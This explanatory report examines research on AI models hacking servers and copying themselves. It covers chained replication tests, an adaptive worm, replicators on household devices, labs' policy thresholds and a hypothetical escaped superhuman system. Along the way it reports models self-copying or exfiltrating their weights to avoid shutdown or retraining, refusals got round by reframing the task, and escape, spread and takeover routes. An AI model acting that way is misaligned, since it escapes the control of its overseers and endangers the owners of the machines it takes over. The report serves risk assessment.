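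Success fell on later hops even though each copy had exactly the same weights as the original. The copies gained administrator rights more often, in 94% of runs on the second hop and 96% on the third, compared with 64% on the first, but they failed more often at transferring the weights and starting the model. The targets also differed from hop to hop, so the three rates don't isolate the effect of being a copy. With only one try at each hop, a chain would get through all three about once in 900 attempts.

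The researchers also tested a chain of self-replication on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. The last copy was working and could have continued.

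This demonstration convincingly shows that such a chain can succeed, but it is weaker evidence of how often one would. If each hop had the model's 33% success rate from the main tests, a chain with one try per hop would reach the fourth machine about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the agent could find the next target under the same name.

### Working out R

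The success rates give a rough value for the reproduction number. If each copy attacks n targets and has a chance p of success with each, then

R = n × p

Each copy in the four-country chain had one target. At a 33% success rate, R would be 0.33 and the spread would soon die out. With four targets per copy, R would be 1.3 and the population would grow.

| Success rate | R with one target | R with four targets | Fewest targets for R above 1 |
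|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.33 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 27% (the same model, counting refusals) | 0.27 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first hop) | 0.19 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 9% (second hop) | 0.09 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 6% (third hop) | 0.06 | 0.3 | 16 |

Qwen3.6-27B could need three to five targets, given its confidence interval. Even with four targets and a 33% chance of success at each, a single escaped copy and its descendants would die out about 43% of the time.

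Four targets is not many, however, and nothing in the software prevents a copy from attacking more. The limits on n are how long the copy survives and how many vulnerable machines it can find.

Three hops in 161 minutes is about 54 minutes a hop. At that pace, a copy that survived for ten days, the median detection time Mandiant reports, could make about 270 attempts. Its R would be about 90 if it never ran out of targets. To keep R below 1, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 2.7 hours.

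If nobody removed any copies and every copy kept attacking new targets one at a time, a 33% success rate would increase the number of copies by a third every 54 minutes, doubling it about every 2.2 hours. The table shows how long one copy would take to fill a given supply of vulnerable machines if growth never slowed. The last column is for a hypothetical open-weight model that copies itself as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen.

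| Vulnerable machines | Time at 33% success | Time at 81% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 29 hours | 14 hours |
| 100,000 | 36 hours | 17 hours |

A real outbreak would slow down towards the end, as Slammer did, but in every case it would still run out of vulnerable machines within a day or two. A hundred times as many machines would add only about 14 hours at the lower success rate. The outbreak's final size would therefore depend on the number of vulnerable machines, and the model's skill would mostly determine how soon it reached that size.

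Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulator, which is a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this result an upper limit. Another 12 hours at the same rate would give 169 million copies. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs two data-centre GPUs, so that many copies would need far more GPUs than exist.

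Nobody knows how many machines are vulnerable. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs, and they think the main obstacle is probably finding ones that a model can both reach and break into, though they did not test this. They expect the number of such servers to grow as capable models get smaller and more organisations buy GPUs. Anthropic's October 2026 study of AI on household devices concerns a much larger pool of machines.

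### A worm that ran short of targets

A second experiment let copies spread until they began to run out of machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. In each of 15 runs, they released it for seven days in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one known weakness. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, over about five generations, and the longest line of descent had seven generations.

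The number of copies rose in roughly a straight line, not exponentially, then levelled off as the worm reached the machines that were hardest to break into. A constant R of about 1.5 would also produce about 20 new copies in five generations, but here R must have fallen as the worm ran short of easy targets.

A network of 33 machines allows only about five doublings, so exponential growth could not have lasted long. At the rate calculated from Palisade's results, five doublings would take 11 hours. After a week, Guan and colleagues' worm had still missed more than a third of the machines. An estimate of spread will be too high if it treats all vulnerable machines as equally easy to infect, even when none of them has any defences.

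The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained administrator rights in only 44%, mostly because the attack code it wrote contained mistakes. Repeated attempts made up for this, since one copy could retry a machine that another had failed to take over. Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a new copy 88% of the time, but it relied on installation tools the researchers had written because the model made too many errors without them.

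Most of these copies were also incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. Copies on the other machines ran the agent's software but sent their queries to a model running elsewhere, and in the main experiment even the copies on the five GPU machines used a shared pool of processors. The researchers tested full copying, including the model, separately, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts. Most of the 20.4 copies therefore do not qualify as self-replication if the definition includes the weights, although they could attack further machines and add to the population.

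This arrangement partly gets around the shortage of GPUs, since the worm can make use of ordinary office computers. It also means defenders could disable the remaining copies by disconnecting every machine that runs the model. But the copies switch to another GPU machine when one disappears, so defenders would have to find all of those machines.

The researchers also added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm broke into these machines in 41 of 67 attempts by reading public information about the flaws. Patching old flaws would therefore not be enough to stop it, although it still relied on weaknesses that people had already found and described.

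### Soft targets and conspicuous copies

Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the result might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection, and each stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. They reply that hacking ability is improving separately and quickly, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. The same objection applies to Guan and colleagues, who also used no defensive software, though they chose not to give their worm any means of hiding.

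The break-in at Hugging Face two months later weakened the first half of O'Reilly's objection by showing that frontier agents could get into a real company with defences. But Hugging Face detected them within days, which supports his point about monitoring. Neither laboratory test provides evidence that a model small enough to copy itself between hijacked machines could do as well as those frontier agents.

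The second objection is that a model copying itself would be easy to notice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not yet copy itself because of the resources it needs.

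Air and colleagues have several answers:

- The agents transferred the weights in different ways and set up each copy differently, so there is no single pattern for defenders to look for.
- Companies that own GPUs often move large models around, so one more transfer may not stand out.
- Some agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face, without any suggestion from the researchers, and so did not need to send them from the machine they already controlled.
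- A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

The second answer is good, because the machines that can run a large model mostly belong to people who work with large models. The comparison with ten days is less fair, because that figure covers intruders who try to stay quiet. An owner can't use a GPU that is busy running someone else's model, and may well notice the same day. Sending 119 gigabytes in an hour also takes more than 260 megabits per second of bandwidth.

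Noticing the spread on the same day might not be enough. By the estimate above, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 2.7 hours while vulnerable machines were still plentiful. Few security teams work that fast by hand. Software that automatically blocks unusual transfers could respond that fast, but neither experiment tested the agents against it.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the Palisade agent "more a worm with a planner attached" than a mind that had learned to multiply. Watkins thought criminals deliberately spreading such agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet on its own.

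### Whether models try without being told

Palisade's agents copied themselves because a prompt told them to, and many others refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs on the first hop, none on the second and 78% on the third. The researchers could often get around a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Someone who wanted to release a worm could also retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

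Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models would make copies without being asked. They put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster of machines and ran each model ten times in each of two scenarios. In the first, the service was overloaded and the model had to restore normal operation. In the second, an automated process kept shutting down parts of the service and the model had to keep it available. Adding copies was a sensible response to both, so the researchers also counted "overuse", meaning runs in which a model made more copies than the task required.

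| Model | Too much work: made copies | Too much work: overuse | Shutdowns: made copies | Shutdowns: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B were equally able to make copies, but one never made too many and the other always did. In the second scenario, the results were almost reversed. A test of ability would not have shown this difference, and a test of inclination in only one scenario would have been misleading about both models.

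Zhang and colleagues describe this as a risk of uncontrolled self-replication, which overstates their results. The copies stayed on a cluster that the models had permission to use, and making one often took a single standard command. A model that starts too many copies of a service to keep it running may simply be overdoing its task. In a further test, the researchers forbade the models to use the cluster's resources, and the share of runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini made copies fell from 90% to 20%. When they added that failure would lead to shutdown, the share rose to 30%. They call this a concerning tendency to ignore rules under threat, but the difference is one run in ten. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying when forbidden to, although in their own table Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every run.

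Other experiments have come closer to what people fear. In one of the Fudan tests, a model working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself elsewhere without being instructed to. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model exfiltrated its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In both experiments, the researchers had constructed a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself elsewhere.

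Without such a reason, copying seems to be rare. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models became much better at it. There is also no sign that the agents in the July incident tried to copy themselves, although they broke many other rules. Air and colleagues think this may change as companies train models to pursue longer tasks, because an agent with a distant goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running. Their argument is reasonable, but so far it rests more on theory than on observations outside contrived tests.

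### Why the labs dropped their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to treat self-replication as an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, but both stopped doing so before Palisade published its results.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, tied replication to ASL-3, the third of its levels of protection. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter argued that under the original wording a score of 50% on replication tests was enough for ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggered a closer look but did not require ASL-3. Version 3, from February 2026, removed replication from the thresholds. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive assets.

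Anthropic says it rewrote the policy partly because the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, and that it prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. These reasons support loosening thresholds of every kind, but they do not explain why replication should be dropped from the policy while automated research stays.

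OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest rules for "tracked" abilities, which must meet five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, be measurable, and pose a credible threat on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of abilities that need more research, saying the account of how it would cause harm was not yet mature enough. A model's ability to replicate therefore no longer delays its release.

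The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He considers it hopeless to defend only against moves that people can describe in detail, especially when the danger is a system acting on its own.

The change has a limited effect because OpenAI treats replication as a separate category only when a model manages it without relying on any of the tracked abilities, which include hacking. A model that spread as Palisade's agents did would therefore come under the cybersecurity rules, which require safeguards before release once a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The change does leave a gap for models that spread without much hacking, for example by renting hardware with money they had earned or stolen. Neither 2026 experiment tested whether models could spread this way.

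OpenAI's framework allows the company to move replication back to the tracked list. It has better grounds to do so than it did in April 2025, because researchers can now measure the whole process from break-in to working copy.

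## Anthropic's October 2026 study of AI on household devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with data-centre GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), have since argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double, but to be hard to stop because nobody could switch it off from one place.

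*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers' summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They tested some of the abilities a replicator would need in separate experiments, each with different models.

### Three experiments

| Experiment | Who did the work | Model installed | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on TV boxes | People | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 real boxes | It ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
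| Coping with unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 types of hardware | It worked on 8 of the 9 |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 emulated Android devices | All 8 in four runs, 7 in the fifth |

In none of the three did a model install a copy of itself.

The TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes, so no single box could have held it. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the study, the researchers divided the model by hand, giving each box two layers (successive stages of the calculation). Each box passed its results to the next over a local network. As 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) points out, each box spent most of its time waiting for the others. The system produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a hundred-word answer would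 take about six minutes.

In the second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to get another small model running on hardware that ranged from a hobbyist circuit board to a Mac and a PC with a high-end gaming graphics card. Qwen could read the error messages and try something else, whereas an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and fails on a machine its author did not plan for.

爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a related test in which Qwen's first attempts succeeded 45% of the time. The researchers then gave each new instance the code and short notes left by the previous one. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without retraining. They also gave Qwen access to advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this didn't help because Qwen often failed to produce useful questions.

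The third experiment came closest to a worm. The researchers set up eight emulated Android devices on cloud servers in a sealed network and started the worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight Chinese model, had to find the other devices, get into them, transfer the files, start Llama and launch the next generation of the worm. Smaller models could do individual steps but often failed to complete the full sequence.

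The devices were easy to get into because each had a debugging connection, meant for software developers, that accepted commands without a password. Saxton reports that the researchers therefore treat the result as an upper bound. Some real devices do have this connection open, and 爱范儿 tells readers how to check their own, but a replicator with no other way in could spread only to those devices.

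GLM-5.2 is also too large to fit on household devices, so it presumably ran on other hardware throughout. Switching it off would almost certainly have stopped the spread, since Llama 3.1 8B is an old and much weaker model. The experiment shows that a capable model can direct an outbreak on small devices, but not that a model running on those devices could sustain one.

### No single place to switch it off

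OpenAI ended the July escape by halting its own processors. A replicator on household devices would not depend on its developer's servers or on an account with an AI company, so neither the developer nor the AI company could cut it off. Any owner could unplug an infected device, but most owners would not know theirs was infected, and nobody has authority over all the devices. Air and colleagues made the same point about any agent that starts replicating outside the infrastructure it was launched on.

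Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could either carry its weights with it or download them again from a public hub. Downloading is simpler, but the company that runs the hub could block the downloads. A worm that carried its own weights would have to send several gigabytes for each new copy, which internet providers could notice.

### How fast it would grow

According to 爱范儿, the researchers used the speed of the real boxes and the computation a deployment takes to estimate that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new model. If every attempt succeeded, the number of copies would double in that time. If 45% succeeded, the number would grow by 45% with each round of attempts and double in roughly two to four days.

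If the outbreak doubled in size every three days, for example, it would grow from one device to two million in about 63 days, since two million is about 21 doublings (2^21 is 2,097,152).

| Day | Doublings | Infected devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 |
| 30 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 45 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 54 | 18 | 262,144 |
| 63 | 21 | 2,097,152 |

If each copy needs 15 boxes, the first copy already occupies 15 and the outbreak would take only 17 more doublings, or 51 days. Either way, defenders would have weeks, whereas they had only minutes with Slammer. But there would be hardly anything to see for the first month. A thousand infected TV boxes scattered around the world could easily go unnoticed, and half of all infections would come in the last three days.

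The example assumes that the replicator loses no devices and always finds new ones. It may also overstate how fast a model that needs a group of devices for each copy would spread. If the model had to solve each of 15 devices from scratch, at 28 to 51 hours per device, a new copy would take between two and a half weeks and a month. If the devices were identical, it could reuse one script and would need far less time.

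### Could internet providers keep up?

According to 爱范儿's summary, the study recommends pushing R below 1 so that the worm dies out, rather than trying to find every copy. It cites research on walled gardens, in which an internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection and tells them to clean the device. This removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers got no notice.

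If infections disappear at a steady rate, losing 92% in 14 days means that the number halves every 3.8 days, and losing 74% means that it halves every 7.2 days. An outbreak shrinks only if removal halves it faster than copying doubles it. In a walled garden, a replicator that copied itself fast enough to double every four days would therefore die back, but one fast enough to double every three days would keep spreading, with its numbers doubling about every two weeks after removals.

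This favors the defenders, because it assumes that every provider in the world detects each infection immediately and acts on it. Many providers seem to have ignored Conficker for years. But an AI replicator would be easier to detect than Conficker was, because in addition to the large transfers, the boxes in a group would have to exchange data constantly while the model ran.

A model spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. At the 92% removal rate, each box would have about a one in six chance of disappearing each day, and the chance that all 15 would last a day is about one in 15. To survive, a copy would need spare boxes or have to replace lost ones faster than it seems able to set them up. Owners who turned off the television and everything connected to it at night would cause the same problem.

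### Two million boxes, or 40 chips

The researchers based their estimate of scale on Kimwolf, a criminal botnet that infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. If each copy ran on 15 devices, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total.

量子位 gives a total of 80,000. Reaching that would require each group to produce 0.6 tokens per second, or a botnet of about 3 million devices at the measured speed. The higher figure may allow for groups that work on several pieces of text at once, since each device would otherwise be idle most of the time. The lower figure is safer because it follows directly from the measured speed.

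The difference matters little, because both totals are small. 量子位 and 爱范儿 both put the botnet's computing power at about 40 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia data-centre chips. The chips that run Qwen3.5-122B rent for $2.50 to $4 an hour each, and at those prices anyone could rent 40 for $100 to $160 an hour. The 2 million boxes would cost $110 million new.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the botnet. The 15 boxes in the experiment shared one local network, but few homes have 15 TV boxes, so most real groups would have to span several households. If each handover between boxes took an extra 50 milliseconds, a plausible delay between home connections, the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second.

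Many slow copies also can't always replace a fast one. Each copy would write about 34,000 tokens a day, and adding copies doesn't speed up a long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last. The botnet would be better suited to work that divides easily, such as trying to break into thousands of devices, which is unfortunately the work a replicator needs to do.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

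Zhou and Freeman see two limits on a household replicator. The model must be small enough to fit (at most about 30 billion parameters by their estimate, even when spread over several boxes) and capable enough to do the whole job. No model they tested meets both requirements. They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports this as a projection that smaller models could reach autonomous replication capability by the end of the year, which omits the step between matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test and spreading in the real world.

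The historical rate of progress is 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index of general AI ability. At that rate, small models would gain three points between the study's publication on 12 October and the end of the year, so to match GLM-5.2 by then, they must already have been close to it on the index. If progress were half as fast, they would catch up in late March 2027, so the date is not very sensitive to the exact rate.

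It is more doubtful that a general index is the right measure. Small models lacked the ability to get through a long series of steps without a serious mistake, and two models with the same index score may differ a lot in that ability. A model that matched GLM-5.2 would also be matching results from emulated devices that already had a way in.

As of early December, the forecast still has a few weeks to run, but Palisade's tests already provide relevant evidence. In those tests, Qwen3.6-27B, a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters, sometimes replicated end to end when the target had a data-centre GPU and little security. Replicating on household devices would be harder, because the same model would run far more slowly and would have to deal with less familiar hardware.

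Saxton's own experiment gives an idea of what a single cheap device can do today. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls part of his house, which has 4 gigabytes of memory, like the TV boxes. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It kept the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and does not exist. This was one informal test of a very small model, and better models will follow. But a model at that level could not run a hacking campaign.

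### How much would the AI add to a botnet?

Critics accept that the scenario is possible but don't think it is very new. Begeek's *Des IA autonomes pourraient bientôt créer leurs propres botnets* (2026) reports that specialists see it as similar to existing botnets, think AI mainly makes criminals' work easier, and still consider ordinary security measures the best protection. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) also calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

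The critics' case is strong for devices like the ones in the replication test. Kimwolf infected 2 million devices without needing a language model on each of them. If a device accepts commands from anyone, a program of a few kilobytes can infect it in seconds, which puts a model that has to send gigabytes and run for a day at a disadvantage. A criminal who wanted AI's help would do better to run a stronger model on rented chips and send its commands to a conventional botnet.

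The comparison works less well over time because a conventional botnet depends on the people who run it. Conficker stopped developing once defenders had shut its creators out. A botnet with a competent model on board could look for new weaknesses and adapt to new devices after its creator had been arrested or lost interest. Qwen's improvement when it inherited notes is slight evidence for this, but it came from repeated attempts at a set-up task. The researchers have not shown a model adapting from one real device to the next.

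### Persistent but weak

Zhou and Freeman's work suggests that one of the conditions for uncontrolled spread is easier to meet than it seemed. Even slow growth can outpace removal if the copies are on devices that nobody maintains. Conficker, a worm with no intelligence, lasted for years on such devices.

The study gives much less reason to think a superhuman system could survive the same way. Household devices are hard to clear, but they can run only small models, and a model becomes slower and more fragile the more boxes it needs. If a model needed 150 boxes at the 92% removal rate, with no spares, the chance of them all lasting a day would be about one in 500 billion. A system that requires specialised hardware would have to hide in data centres, which have fewer machines and owners who pay attention to them.

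That limit applies to a model's size, and small models get more capable every year. Nobody has shown whether superhuman ability could fit into 30 billion parameters. A larger system could also use small replicators as helpers, and might leave them with stolen passwords or instructions, so that removing the larger system would not stop everything it had started. OpenAI ran into a simple version of this problem during its clean-up in July, when later agents found the signing keys that earlier ones had left behind.

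A botnet of weak models would be dangerous in more familiar ways. It could steal data, flood websites with traffic and cost a lot to clean up. According to 爱范儿, the researchers recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world where such replicators persist. That is reasonable advice for weak models, which defenders can study and outthink, but people could not count on being able to live alongside a hostile superhuman system.

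## A superhuman system outside its lab: a hypothetical case

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system is superhuman at hacking, planning and research together, so the last condition in the chain can only be tested with a hypothetical case. Suppose a leading lab has just trained a 1-trillion-parameter model that meets that standard and has aims that conflict with the lab's. An engineer makes a mistake in something that every layer of security depends on, and the model finds the mistake. It compresses its weights to half a terabyte and sends them to an outside server. The transfer takes just over an hour at 1 gigabit per second, or four to five days if the connection is limited to 10 megabits per second.

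The weights are now on a machine the lab does not control, and no person is in charge of them. What happens next depends partly on hardware and money, which can be estimated, and on how much superhuman ability would help the system, which nobody has measured.

### Why escape might be decisive

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think people would lose a contest with such a system. Yudkowsky often compares it to playing chess against the best computer program, where a spectator can be sure the program will win without being able to predict its moves. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which gets a copy of itself out of the company that made it and goes on to destroy humanity. They present the story as one possible path and expect a real system would find a better one.

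Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an argument that relies less on extraordinary intelligence in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to grant that AI systems with roughly human abilities are cooperating to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether they could succeed. His answer turns on numbers, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The same amount of computation would run a copy for

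10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and buy more hardware.

People could respond by switching off the data centres. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would therefore want a "headquarters", some property where they could run servers safely. Its official owners could be human allies whom the AIs had paid, deceived or threatened. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the evidence of what they were doing there.

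The several hundred million copies would run on the developer's hardware, which an escaped model would leave behind. Karnofsky argues that such a model could still spread if people had kept human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more servers. To an outsider, this might look like a firm renting computers for automated trading.

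There isn't much spare computing power in 2026. Demand still exceeds supply, according to *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI. An escaped system would have to compete with paying customers for nearly every machine. This weakens the argument about a lone escape, but not the one about AIs that already run throughout the economy.

### What one copy needs

The imagined model takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight and half that at 4 bits. Data centre servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so one copy needs roughly one server.

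| Server with eight chips | Total memory | Holds the model at 8 bits? | Holds it at 4 bits? | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 gigabytes | No | Yes | $22 | $192,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 1,440 gigabytes | Yes | Yes | $76 | $667,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,300 gigabytes | Yes | Yes | $87 | $760,000 |

The H100 figures use the price customers paid in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 per chip per hour, which would bring the annual rent to about $247,000. The newer chips' prices are estimates for late November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and may not be strictly comparable.

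Labs do not usually publish the size of their best models, and a superhuman one might be much larger. A 4-bit copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes and need four B200 servers, which would cost about $2.7 million a year. These requirements would slow its spread but not rule it out.

A server can also run many agents from one set of weights. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that used all its 1 trillion parameters would need 10^14 operations per second to write 50 tokens per second. This matches Karnofsky's figure for one copy. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If the chips reach 30% of that, one server can run

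8 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.3 / 10^14 = 48

agents at once. The 30% is an assumption. Long tasks would lower the number of agents because each one needs memory for its own work, while a model that used only some of its parameters for each token could run more.

On these figures, 21 H100 servers could run about 1,000 agents for $4 million a year. The system could therefore match the workforce of the opponent described in the draft SL5 standard before it spread far.

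### How many servers there are

Nobody has an exact count of suitable servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch reports, the total would have reached about 24 million by July. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports another Epoch estimate, that more than 60 of the largest data centres had capacity equal to 12 million H100s in July, about 27% of the world's total. That implies a total of about 44 million. Some of those data centres were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference.

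If every chip were an H100, 24 to 44 million of them would fill 3 to 5.5 million servers. But faster chips count as more than one H100 (about 2.3 for Google's TPUv7, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*). If every chip were that fast, they would fill only 1.3 to 2.4 million servers. The true number is probably between one and six million, although some of these chips are installed in other arrangements and many would need different software.

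Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, gives a much lower minimum. It counts 460,904 H100s and closely related chips in publicly known clusters, enough for about 58,000 servers.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025. These companies have large security teams and strong reasons to know what their chips are doing. The other 29% would be between about 380,000 and 1.6 million servers. The next table shows how many the system would gain if it hijacked various shares of them.

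| Share of those servers hijacked | Servers | Agents, at 48 per server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 to 160 | 1,800 to 7,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 380 to 1,600 | 18,000 to 77,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,800 to 16,000 | 180,000 to 770,000 |

No data show which row is realistic. The first seems plausible for a very good hacker. The third would require thousands of owners to overlook the loss of equipment that rents for roughly $500 to $2,100 a day per server. The system might run only when a machine is idle, but high demand leaves little idle time. Like earlier worms, it would also spread more slowly as it ran out of easy targets.

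### Hacking skill in December 2026

The number of servers an escaped system could take over depends on its hacking skill, and models have improved at hacking very quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network, which had no deliberately planted way in.

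Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The simulated network has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on each machine. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to gain control of the research area, and they did original security research and built their own tools to do it.

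| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At October prices, $168 would rent one H100 server for less than eight hours. An escaped system with similar skill could therefore afford to attack many networks, and cost would not be its main limit.

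But the test left out most of what makes a hijacked server hard to keep. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' standard protections. The network had automatic security software, but no human or AI security team to notice the models and respond. Zorz notes that a mistake in the network's set-up let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to shield them. The network was also small and had no real users.

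So the result is good evidence that a model can get into a hardened network, but weak evidence that it could stay there unnoticed while running a large model on the owner's chips. The July break-in, which Hugging Face noticed within days, is better evidence about detection.

Current models are also less impressive on other tests. Irregular, the company that built the hacking exercises in Anthropic's incidents, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. It solved only 30% of the supposedly easier "Medium" challenges, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Still, a system that hacks better than every human expert should presumably solve some of the Elite challenges.

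OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it has since rated both Astra models Critical. This level of skill is alarming, but it covers only hacking. A system could reach it and still be poor at managing money, judging people or planning over several years.

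### Paying for hardware

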